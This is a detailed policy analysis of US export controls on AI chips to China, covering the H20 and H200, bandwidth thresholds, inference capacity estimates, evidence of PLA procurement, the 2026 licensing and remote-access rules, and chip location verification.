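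Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. If the official is right, the narrowing gap is weak evidence of whether chip controls work, because Chinese developers are partly relying on the results of American training.

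The third route is theft, which could remove the delay altogether. Model weights are stored as files, and those of DeepSeek-R1 take up about 671 GB, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in an hour and a half. The weights of Meta's first Llama model leaked online in 2023, soon after the company shared them with outside researchers. There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a Chinese organisation running weights stolen from a leading American lab, so theft remains a risk rather than an explanation of China's progress.

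Someone who stole a trained model would need chips with a lot of memory to run it, such as the H20, but would not need a training cluster. A company that offered the stolen model to the public would risk discovery, because outsiders could compare its answers with the original's. An intelligence agency could use the model secretly and with far fewer chips. The stolen model would also become outdated, and the thief would then have to steal the next one or learn to improve the one they had.

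### More computing at the time of use

Reasoning models usually do better on hard problems when they can think for longer or make several attempts. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it reported that R1-Zero, an experimental version, solved 71.0% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition with one attempt at each. When R1-Zero attempted each problem 64 times and gave its most common answer, the score rose to 86.7%. This roughly halved the errors but took 64 times as much computing.

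The gain can be larger when a program can check the answers, because a single success is then enough. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem on 10% of attempts has an 88% chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts. If it succeeds on only 0.1% of attempts, that chance is 2%. Extra inference therefore helps most with tasks just within a model's reach and is nearly useless for tasks far beyond it.

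Finding software flaws is a good example of a task with checkable answers, since an attack on a test machine either works or doesn't. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested a Z.ai model that anyone can download. They found that it could build complete attacks by itself, five months after Anthropic had announced the first model able to do so. An attacker with more chips can run such a model on more programs and make more attempts on each.

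Somala adds that Chinese developers are good at getting more out of each chip. If the controls left China with a fifteenth of the American hardware but its models ran 30 times as efficiently, China could do twice as much inference as the United States. The figure of 30 rounds up DeepSeek-R1's roughly 27-fold cost advantage over OpenAI's o1. That is a poor basis for comparing two countries, because it covers one pair of models at one moment, and DeepSeek published many of its methods, which American companies can copy.

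### Agents that do research

The third premise matters most for the aim of delay. If agents can design and run experiments, inference chips produce better models as well as more output from existing ones. Somala argues that even a small initial advantage could compound, because each improvement makes the agents better at finding the next.

But Somala also says that the experiments need training compute. Suppose a research project spends half its time on thinking and programming and half on running experiments. Even if unlimited agents reduced the first half to almost nothing, the project would still take half its original time. H20s could run some of the experiments, especially on inference methods and reinforcement learning, but they are a bad choice for testing a new way to pre-train a large model.

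No Chinese developer seems to have published results on how much agents running on H20s speed up its research. There is better evidence that a developer can improve a model without repeating the pre-training. Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Post-training includes reinforcement learning, whose rollouts suit the H20. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that the new model was 50% better at coding by Z.ai's own measure. Z.ai's statement shows why withholding pre-training chips may delay a rival less than it used to, though it does not show that Z.ai used H20s for the post-training.

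### What a million H20s could run

The effect on use is easier to estimate. Take one million H20s, roughly what Nvidia shipped in 2024, running DeepSeek-R1. The estimate rests on these assumptions:

- 800,000 of the chips are working at any time.
- Each chip either reads 2,060 tokens a second or writes 675 tokens a second for 32 requests, as Ant Group measured.
- An agent spends half its time writing and half waiting for tools, so each writing chip can handle 64 agents.
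- An agent reads three new tokens for each one it writes, and the operator keeps the KV cache for everything it has read before.

The operator should divide the chips so that neither stage waits for the other:

Writing chips = working chips ÷ (1 + tokens read per token written × 675 ÷ 2,060)

This gives about 403,000 chips for writing and 397,000 for reading. At 675 tokens a second each, the writing chips would produce about 23.5 trillion tokens a day. Together, the two groups would support about 26 million agents, each writing about 21 tokens a second while active, or 910,000 a day.

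Memory limits make that figure too high for most serious work. In Liu's calculation for 16 H20s, each chip has room for about 330,000 tokens of cache, so 64 agents sharing a chip could have only about 5,000 tokens of history each. An agent working on a large program may need ten times as much.

| Kind of agent | Tokens written per day | Agents at once |
|---|---|---|
| Short history, reads 3 tokens per token written | 23.5 trillion | 26 million |
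| Short history, reads 10 tokens per token written | 10.9 trillion | 12 million |
| History of 50,000 tokens, reads 3 tokens per token written | 4.4 trillion | 4.8 million |

The last row assumes that waiting agents stay in memory and that active ones still write 21 tokens a second, although long histories would slow them somewhat. An operator could fit more agents by moving the waiting agents' caches to cheaper storage.

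R1 dates from January 2025, and agents built on it would be weak by late 2026 standards. But a newer model would not necessarily reduce the numbers much. Ant Group got up to 760 tokens per second per chip from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, using the higher-memory version of the H20 for decode.

Even the lowest figure is large enough to matter to an economy. It also shows why Heim cared more about the number of chips than their quality. He said selling 200,000 H20s would be very different from selling a million, and by this estimate the smaller sale would support fewer than a million agents with long histories.

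### The case that the controls still work

Defenders of the sales can accept all of this and still argue that the controls achieve their main purpose. Pre-training a frontier model requires high computing speed, which the H20 lacks, and US rules blocked the sale of faster chips to China when the H20 went on sale. A developer that relies on post-training will eventually need a better base model. GLM-5.3 shows that a developer can delay that point, but nobody knows for how long.

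Chinese developers also have other chips to train on. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, cite reports that Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) uses Huawei's chips for training. This weakens the claim that pre-training needs American chips, but it isn't a reason to block H20 sales. If anything, it makes the H20 less important to the delay.

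Defenders can also point out that running more copies of a lagging model does not make it catch up. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 trailed the best American models, and the results for its successor, GLM-5.3, are mixed. eWeek reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, while Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which tests building working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

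More chips would allow extra attempts at each task, but these would narrow that gap only on tasks GLM-5.3 sometimes solves. The rest would require a better model. If GLM-5.3 had the same 54.4% chance on every task, a second attempt would raise its score to 79%. The real gain would be smaller, because a model tends to solve the same tasks each time and fail on the same others. A lag of several months can matter a great deal in cyber defence, where it gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers find them. It matters less to a factory that needs an adequate model for routine work.

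Another objection is that Chinese chips can also run models. McFaul and Bresnick note that DeepSeek and Alibaba have committed to using more domestic chips for inference. But Huawei is short of the fast memory that decode needs, so H20s would have added to China's capacity in 2025 rather than simply replacing Huawei's chips.

Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad. In November 2026 the US government issued new rules to restrict remote access to advanced American chips (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). The rules cover sales to third-party data centres and require licences for five more countries (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). If the rules work, chips inside China will become more valuable, and so will any permission to sell them there.

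Keeping H20s out of China would do less to stop Chinese models from spreading abroad. Moolenaar warned in a letter published by the House Select Committee on China (2025) that large H20 sales could help China develop powerful free models and make them the global standard. The chips could help with development, but a foreign company that downloads an open-weight model runs it on its own hardware. China would need its own inference chips mainly to offer the model as an online service.

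### The former officials' letter

On 28 July 2025, two weeks after Nvidia announced that H20 sales would resume, 20 former officials and policy experts wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick asking him to stop them. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2025). The signatories included Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency.

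The letter disputes that the H20 is outdated and calls it "a potent accelerator" of China's most advanced AI work. It says that the chip outperforms the H100 at inference, that Nvidia could use the same parts for American customers, and that the reversal would weaken export controls generally by encouraging China to ask for more. For the comparison with the H100, it cites an IFP report co-written by Tim Fist, who also signed the letter. The H20 outperforms the H100 only for small batches, which the letter does not mention.

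The signatories wrote that they "fully expect" China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) to use the H20 and the models it runs, and mentioned autonomous weapons, surveillance and faster battlefield decisions. They based this on military-civil fusion, Beijing's policy of adapting commercial technology for the armed forces, and on a US official's statement that DeepSeek had willingly supported Chinese military and intelligence operations. The letter gives no example of the PLA using an H20.

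Nvidia called the criticism "misguided", according to The Decoder's *Former officials say Nvidia’s H20 chip will aid China’s military AI*. The company said the H20 would not enhance anyone's military capabilities and would help America win developers' support. The military claim is a prediction about every possible buyer, and it is at least as hard to defend as the letter's prediction, because a chip that runs a chatbot can also run a system for sorting intelligence reports.

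### Evidence of military use

The best public evidence that the PLA wants H20s comes from its procurement notices. McFaul and Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found a July 2025 request for a server with H20s. The buyer wanted it for simulating a "demonstration and verification system", which the researchers think could be useful for modelling weapons, among other things.

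Neowin's *China's military reportedly tried to acquire Nvidia chips for AI servers* relays a Business Insider report on three more requests, for at least eight H20s in a system able to run the full version of DeepSeek-R1. Eight H20s have 768 GB of memory, enough for the model's 671 GB of weights and probably for dozens of short conversations at once. Eight H100s have only 640 GB, so the H20 is more convenient for an office that wants to run R1 on one server.

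A request does not prove delivery, and there seems to be no public proof that a PLA unit received or used an H20. Larger studies of procurement do not prove delivery either, and they mostly concern other chips. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* describes the data company WireScreen's analysis of more than 3,800 tenders from 2019 to 2025. Military buyers asked for specific models 540 times, and nearly half of those requests were for Nvidia's A100 or A800. WireScreen's own summary of the study, *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026), also names the H100 and H800 but not the H20.

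The quantities of restricted chips in public records are small. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), by C4ADS, a Washington research group that studies illicit networks, counted at least 56 restricted American-designed chips, worth $1.7 million, in contracts from Chinese universities and research institutes between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. Some of these buyers had obscured ties to the military or intelligence services. The count is a minimum, because buyers can hide chips inside larger orders and the most sensitive purchases may never appear in public.

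There is better evidence that the PLA uses Chinese models. A 2025 Reuters investigation, carried by the Jerusalem Post, reported a dozen PLA tenders that year mentioning DeepSeek and one mentioning Alibaba's Qwen. McFaul and Bresnick found requests to use DeepSeek for translation, analyzing flight paths, commanding unmanned vehicles and training in cyberattacks. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners, though Reuters could not verify the claim.

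The PLA's use of DeepSeek makes controls on training relevant to military power, because the PLA benefits when civilian developers improve their models. In a January 2026 letter, Moolenaar accused Nvidia of giving DeepSeek extensive technical support (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2026). But the documents behind the accusation dated from 2024, when DeepSeek's work relied on H800s. Moolenaar also acknowledged that there was no public sign of military use at the time, according to The Standard's *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*.

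Nvidia's Jensen Huang has argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips, for security reasons. Beijing's warnings against using H20s for government and national security work partly support this. But the continuing requests for Nvidia hardware show that at least some units were willing to take the risk. Reuters also found 35 patent applications from universities with military links that mentioned Nvidia's A100, compared with 15 that mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips.

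For small military systems, neither side's policy on new sales makes much difference. China already has about 1.5 million H20s, and a unit that needs eight could get them from a Chinese reseller even if Nvidia shipped no more. The volume of sales would matter much more if the PLA ran large numbers of agents for cyber operations or intelligence analysis. McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot assess the scale of the PLA's use of American chips from public tenders, so the most serious version of the military argument has the least public evidence.

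## Rules that count memory bandwidth

The US government has twice used memory bandwidth to decide which AI processors Nvidia may sell to China. In April 2025 it set a limit low enough to block the H20. In January 2026 it set a higher limit that allowed the H200, which has more bandwidth than the H20 and nearly seven times its computing speed. Officials could also ban any chip with fast memory attached, cap the number sold, restrict who may use the chips, or check where they are, but each of these measures leaves a gap.

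### The limits in the April 2025 letters

Nvidia described its April 2025 letter only in words. Intel gave its Chinese customers numbers, which the Financial Times reported that month. A chip needed a licence if it met any of these conditions:

- memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 GB/s
- input and output bandwidth, which includes links to other chips, of at least 1,100 GB/s
- a total of at least 1,700 GB/s for the two together

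If Nvidia's letter used the same numbers, the limit on total bandwidth would explain the letter's phrase "combination thereof". The H20's 900 GB/s links are within the limit on connection bandwidth, but its memory bandwidth is nearly three times what the letters allowed.

Reuters reported in August 2025 that Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation processor that Chinese regulators later told companies to stop testing, had a memory bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s. That is 0.14% below the limit, a narrower margin than the H20's 1.3% under the 2023 speed threshold. Nvidia also cut the bandwidth of its top gaming card for China from 1,792 GB/s to 1,344 GB/s.

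The limit did make the product worse. With a model of 70 billion 8-bit weights and one user, a processor with 1,398 GB/s of memory bandwidth can generate at most 20 tokens a second, compared with 57 on an H20. A buyer could split the model across three RTX Pro 6000Ds, which together have slightly more memory bandwidth than one H20. But chips that share a model have to exchange results constantly, and the limit on total bandwidth leaves each chip only about 300 GB/s for its connections, a third of what the H20's links carry.

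Small models avoid this problem. A model with 8 billion weights fits easily on one card and could generate up to 175 tokens a second for a single user. To serve more people, the operator buys more cards and puts a copy of the model on each. A bandwidth threshold therefore slows large models' answers more than it limits the total inference a country can do.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) faced the same difficulty with computing speed in 2023 and responded by limiting performance density. It could limit bandwidth per square millimetre of processor in the same way. It would have to exempt chips with low total bandwidth, or the rule would also cover cheap gaming cards, which surround a small processor with fast memory. It would also need to keep a limit on computing speed, because a fast processor with slow memory can still handle prefill.

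A chip could also avoid the threshold by using a different kind of memory. The letters counted traffic to and from DRAM, the memory used in HBM and graphics cards. Some inference chips instead keep the model's weights in SRAM, which is part of the processor itself. Groq's first chip has only 230 megabytes of SRAM but reads it at about 80 TB/s, 20 times the H20's bandwidth. A 70-gigabyte model needs about 300 of these chips. The US thresholds for processing speed already cover Groq's chip, but an SRAM chip with a slower processor could comply with a DRAM limit however fast its internal memory was.

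### Banning chips with HBM attached

The December 2024 control on HBM exempted memory already mounted on a processor. If BIS removed that exemption, the H20 would need a licence because of its six stacks of memory, and Nvidia could not avoid the rule by slowing the processor further.

A rule covering every chip that contains controlled HBM would be easy to enforce, since officials would only need to check whether the memory is there. But it would treat a processor with one stack the same as a processor with eight. BIS also set the bandwidth limit for HBM very low, at 2 GB/s per square millimetre. Each memory stack on Nvidia's V100, a chip from 2017, exceeds that limit, providing 225 GB/s from roughly 92 square millimetres, or about 2.4 GB/s per square millimetre. The rule would in effect require a licence for nearly every data-centre AI chip of the past decade.

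It would also miss the RTX Pro 6000D, which uses ordinary graphics memory. Huawei's 950PR is another fast AI chip with slower memory.

### Capping the total

Heim distinguishes between selling 200,000 H20s and selling a million, which suggests a limit on quantity. It is hard to choose what to count, because a cap on one resource gives buyers a reason to choose chips that have more of another.

A cap on chip exports to China would have to count both total processing performance (TPP) and memory bandwidth. If the government capped only TPP, at the total for a million H20s, the exporter could send a million H20s or about 150,000 H200s. The H20s would provide 4.0 million TB/s of memory bandwidth and the H200s only 0.7 million, so a buyer interested in inference would take the H20s. If the government instead capped only bandwidth, at 4.0 million TB/s, the exporter could send 833,000 H200s, which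 have 5.6 times the computing speed of the million H20s.

A cap on new sales also leaves out the roughly 1.5 million H20s already in China, smuggled chips and whatever Huawei makes.

### The January 2026 policy

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25% fee, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security put the decision into the regulations on 15 January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that have both a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.

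| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Below both ceilings |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 GB/s | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 3,350 GB/s | Yes |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 GB/s | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 GB/s | Yes |
| Nvidia B300 | over 50,000 | 8,000 GB/s | No |

Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) calls the eligible category narrow. The law firm is right that the newest chips are excluded, but all the Hopper chips Nvidia has sold fall under the ceilings, including those that BIS had spent three years keeping out of China.

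An applicant also has to meet conditions on supply, volume, testing and customers:

- **Supply.** Exports must not delay any American order for the applicant's advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times, or divert factory capacity from American users.
- **Volume.** Exports of a chip to China and Macau must not exceed 50% of what the company has shipped to American customers since the chip went on sale.
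- **Testing.** An independent American laboratory must confirm the specifications before each shipment leaves the United States. It may test a sample that it picks itself.
- **Customers.** The chips must not go to military or intelligence users, and the buyer must screen anyone who will use them remotely.

The supply condition imposes by regulation some of what the GAIN AI Act, which Congress dropped in December 2025, would have required. It also addresses the complaint that chips for China use factory capacity that American buyers need. But Nvidia was still reporting supply constraints in August 2026, and its Hopper and Blackwell chips are made with closely related TSMC processes, so it is hard to see how the company could certify that H200 exports delayed no other customer. Whether it can depends largely on what BIS accepts as a normal lead time.

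BIS describes the volume limit in two ways. The introduction to the rule compares quantities of the product, while the regulation compares aggregate TPP. The two give the same result for a single model with fixed specifications. Both apply to each model separately, so every eligible chip model has its own allowance, and neither counts memory bandwidth.

The customer conditions are stricter about training than about inference. If a Chinese cloud company rents out the chips, its customers need approval from BIS to share model weights trained on them with anyone not named in the licence application. Read literally, this would stop a developer from publishing an open-weight model trained on rented H200s. The restriction does not cover models trained elsewhere and only run on the chips. The rule also bars military users from accessing the chips remotely, but it is unclear whether that includes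 an officer using a public chatbot.

BIS can verify a chip's bandwidth more easily than how the chip is used after export. A laboratory in the United States can measure bandwidth, but once the chip is in China, the U.S. government relies mainly on what the buyer tells the exporter. Nvidia's general counsel has said that the company sees little of how its Chinese customers use its products.

### Whether the H20 qualifies

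The H20 is far below the speed ceiling and well below the bandwidth ceiling, but the other conditions could bar or limit its export. BIS says the policy covers the H200 and less advanced chips only if they were commercially available in the United States when it published the rule, and Nvidia built the H20 for China. Even if a few American companies have bought some, Nvidia could export only half as many H20s as it had sold in the United States.

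These conditions close the loophole that led to the H800, the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D. A company can still design a chip to fit just under the ceilings, but it has to sell two in the United States for every one it sends to China, and American buyers have no reason to want a deliberately slowed processor.

The policy therefore favours the stronger chip. The H200 qualifies because Americans buy it, and the H20, which they don't buy, probably doesn't. The rule does not mention the H20 or the April 2025 letters. BIS licensed some H20 sales in August 2025, before the policy existed, and could presumably approve more the same way.

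### Why a limit on bandwidth admitted the H200

BIS used memory bandwidth in the April 2025 letters to determine which chips needed a licence, and in the January policy to determine which chips have a reasonable chance of getting one. It can make either kind of limit stricter or more lenient by changing the threshold, which it raised from 1,400 GB/s to 6,500 GB/s.

BIS seems to have set the new limits to fit the decision Trump had already announced, starting from the two chips he had named. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, less than 1% below the ceiling, and its memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s is 8% below the bandwidth limit. Limits based on what a Chinese developer could do with the chips would be unlikely to fall so closely above an AMD product.

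Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, gave the agency's official explanation in a press release, saying that controlled H200 sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". This is close to the argument for selling the H20, that Chinese developers should stay on Nvidia's software.

The policy also resembles Rhodium Group's "sliding scale", but it goes further than matching Huawei. Huawei's Ascend 910C has a TPP of about 12,000 and a bandwidth of 3,200 GB/s. The H200's TPP is about a third higher, and its bandwidth is half again as high. Much lower ceilings would have been enough if the aim had been to offer China chips slightly better than Huawei's.

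### The 25% charge

Trump first described the payment as a fee, which would have run into the same legal objections as the 15% arrangement for the H20. The government instead made it a 25% tariff under Section 232, a law that lets the president tax imports on national security grounds. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* dates the tariff proclamation to 14 January 2026, the day before the licensing policy took effect. The tariff applied to chips with the same performance limits as that policy.

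For this arrangement to work, the chips have to enter the United States. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and BIS kept the presumption of denial for shipments to China from anywhere except the United States. An H200 therefore goes from Taiwan to an American laboratory, incurs the tariff, and then goes to China.

### What Nvidia sold

Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s. Reuters reported in May 2026 that each could buy up to 75,000 chips, and a later report gave the figure as 100,000, for a total of about 750,000 to a million. The volume limit would have allowed that many only if Nvidia shipped 1.5 to 2 million H200s to American customers. Huang has said that Nvidia sold 4 million Hopper chips outside China, including H100s, so the limit could have stopped sales before the companies used up their allowances.

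Sales never got near that point. Kessler told a House committee in July that shipments were still "trivial", and Beijing was admitting only small numbers. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China jumped to $2.4 billion. That is about 96,000 chips at $25,000 each, the average price Huang's figures imply for Hopper chips outside China. A 25% duty on the full amount would bring the government $600 million, whereas Nvidia paid nothing under the H20 arrangement.

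The report that 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by November is hard to reconcile with these accounts. That many chips would be worth about $15 billion at the same price, but Nvidia's sales of Hopper products to China in the two quarters to October were less than $3.3 billion. Nvidia may not have booked some of the chips as sales, some may have reached Hong Kong through other sellers, or the count may be wrong.

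The published figures don't show whether any of the $2.4 billion came from H20s, because Nvidia reports them only as "Hopper" products. Probably very little of it did. Nvidia stated in a filing that summer that it had been unable to sell its H20 inventory, and Beijing had opposed the H20 more firmly than the H200.

Nvidia announced on 17 November, the week after Huang resigned, that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China. Kress did not say whether the halt was permanent, and Reuters reported that the halt raised doubts about the whole licensing arrangement. *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that Nvidia created a board committee the same day to oversee export controls and national security policy. Beijing's import limits, the difficulty of certifying American supply and pressure from Congress could each have contributed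 to the halt, but the licences do not seem to have been the obstacle.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS had issued another rule the day before Nvidia's announcement. It concerns computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, which ChinaTalk estimates at more than a third of their total.

Renting had been legal because BIS did not regard it as an export. The agency took that position on cloud computing in a 2009 opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. The rule took effect on 19 November, and data centres that already had such customers got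 90 days to obtain a licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) includes inference in its stated purpose, referring to computing power that can be used for "training or running" advanced models, but the rule's threshold measures only computing speed. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a data centre crosses the threshold when it gives customers covered by the rule access to more than 12 million TPP, which is about 760 H100s or H200s.

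Over 100 days at 40% utilisation, 760 H100s could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than the compute reported for Tencent's Hunyuan-Large. That many chips would be too few to train a frontier model but enough to run a modest online service. If half the chips generated answers at the speeds LMSYS reported for H100s running DeepSeek-V3, they would produce about 92 billion tokens a day with 2,000-token prompts, or about 70 billion with 4,000-token prompts.

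A company could also rent just under the limit from several unconnected data centres. This would work badly for pre-training but much better for inference, where each site can run its own copies of the model. BIS tried to prevent it by adding together "linked" data centres, which share resources and balance work between them, but independent sites with the same customer may not count as linked.

The rule does not seem to cover the H20. Morrison Foerster list the controlled chips by export category, and those categories depend on the 2023 speed and density thresholds, which the H20 falls below. The April 2025 letter covers H20s sold to China or to companies with Chinese parents, but not those sold to a Malaysian company that rents them to ByteDance. The November rule added a licence requirement for five countries, including Malaysia, but it uses the same categories. Few data centres outside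 China have wanted H20s so far, but some might if renting faster chips becomes difficult.

AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports a forecast by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Chinese developers may respond by training their models at home and running them abroad. That would make fast chips such as the H200 more valuable inside China and inference chips such as the H20 less valuable. The article also reports that SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since BIS issued the rule.

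BIS also used the rule to repeal the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which it had never enforced. The repeal removed a planned control on exporting the weights of advanced models. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the new rule. BIS's summary lists no change to the January ceilings for the H200.

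### Checking where chips are

Location verification would address a different problem, the chip that ends up somewhere other than where the exporter sent it. One method uses the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay:

Greatest possible distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply. A chip's owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem closer without stealing the key.

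Locating chips by the round-trip time of a signal would help against the smuggling of H100s and Blackwell chips. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis reported that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China. The method would do little about an H20 or a licensed H200, because those chips are supposed to be in China. A timing error of one millisecond shifts the estimated distance by 100 kilometres, so the method could not tell a company's data centre from an army base in the same city. It also would not show who was using the chip or whether they were training a model or running one.

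A legal requirement to track chips could also end the sales it was meant to make safe. The Cyberspace Administration of China cited American tracking proposals when it summoned Nvidia over the H20, and a legal requirement would give Chinese regulators much better evidence than they had then. Nvidia introduced optional monitoring software in December 2025 that can report a chip's location, but a smuggler has no reason to install it.

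### Bills in Congress

Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act of May 2025 would require location checks for advanced chips. Other bills would limit the administration's freedom to approve sales. Representative Brian Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress 30 days to review and potentially block a proposed sale of advanced chips to China, much as it can with arms sales. Mast's committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, a week after BIS published the H200 policy. The SAFE CHIPS Act, a bipartisan Senate bill from December 2025, would have prevented the administration from loosening the controls for 30 months.

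In January 2026, the House also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring rented computing power under export controls. Johnson reported that BIS cited the 2018 export control act when it acted on the same problem in November, which suggests that the bill had not become law. BIS also relied on the 2018 act for the H200 policy, and the act let it issue both rules without first asking for comments. The administration could therefore lower the January ceilings, or raise them to admit Blackwell chips, as quickly as it introduced them.
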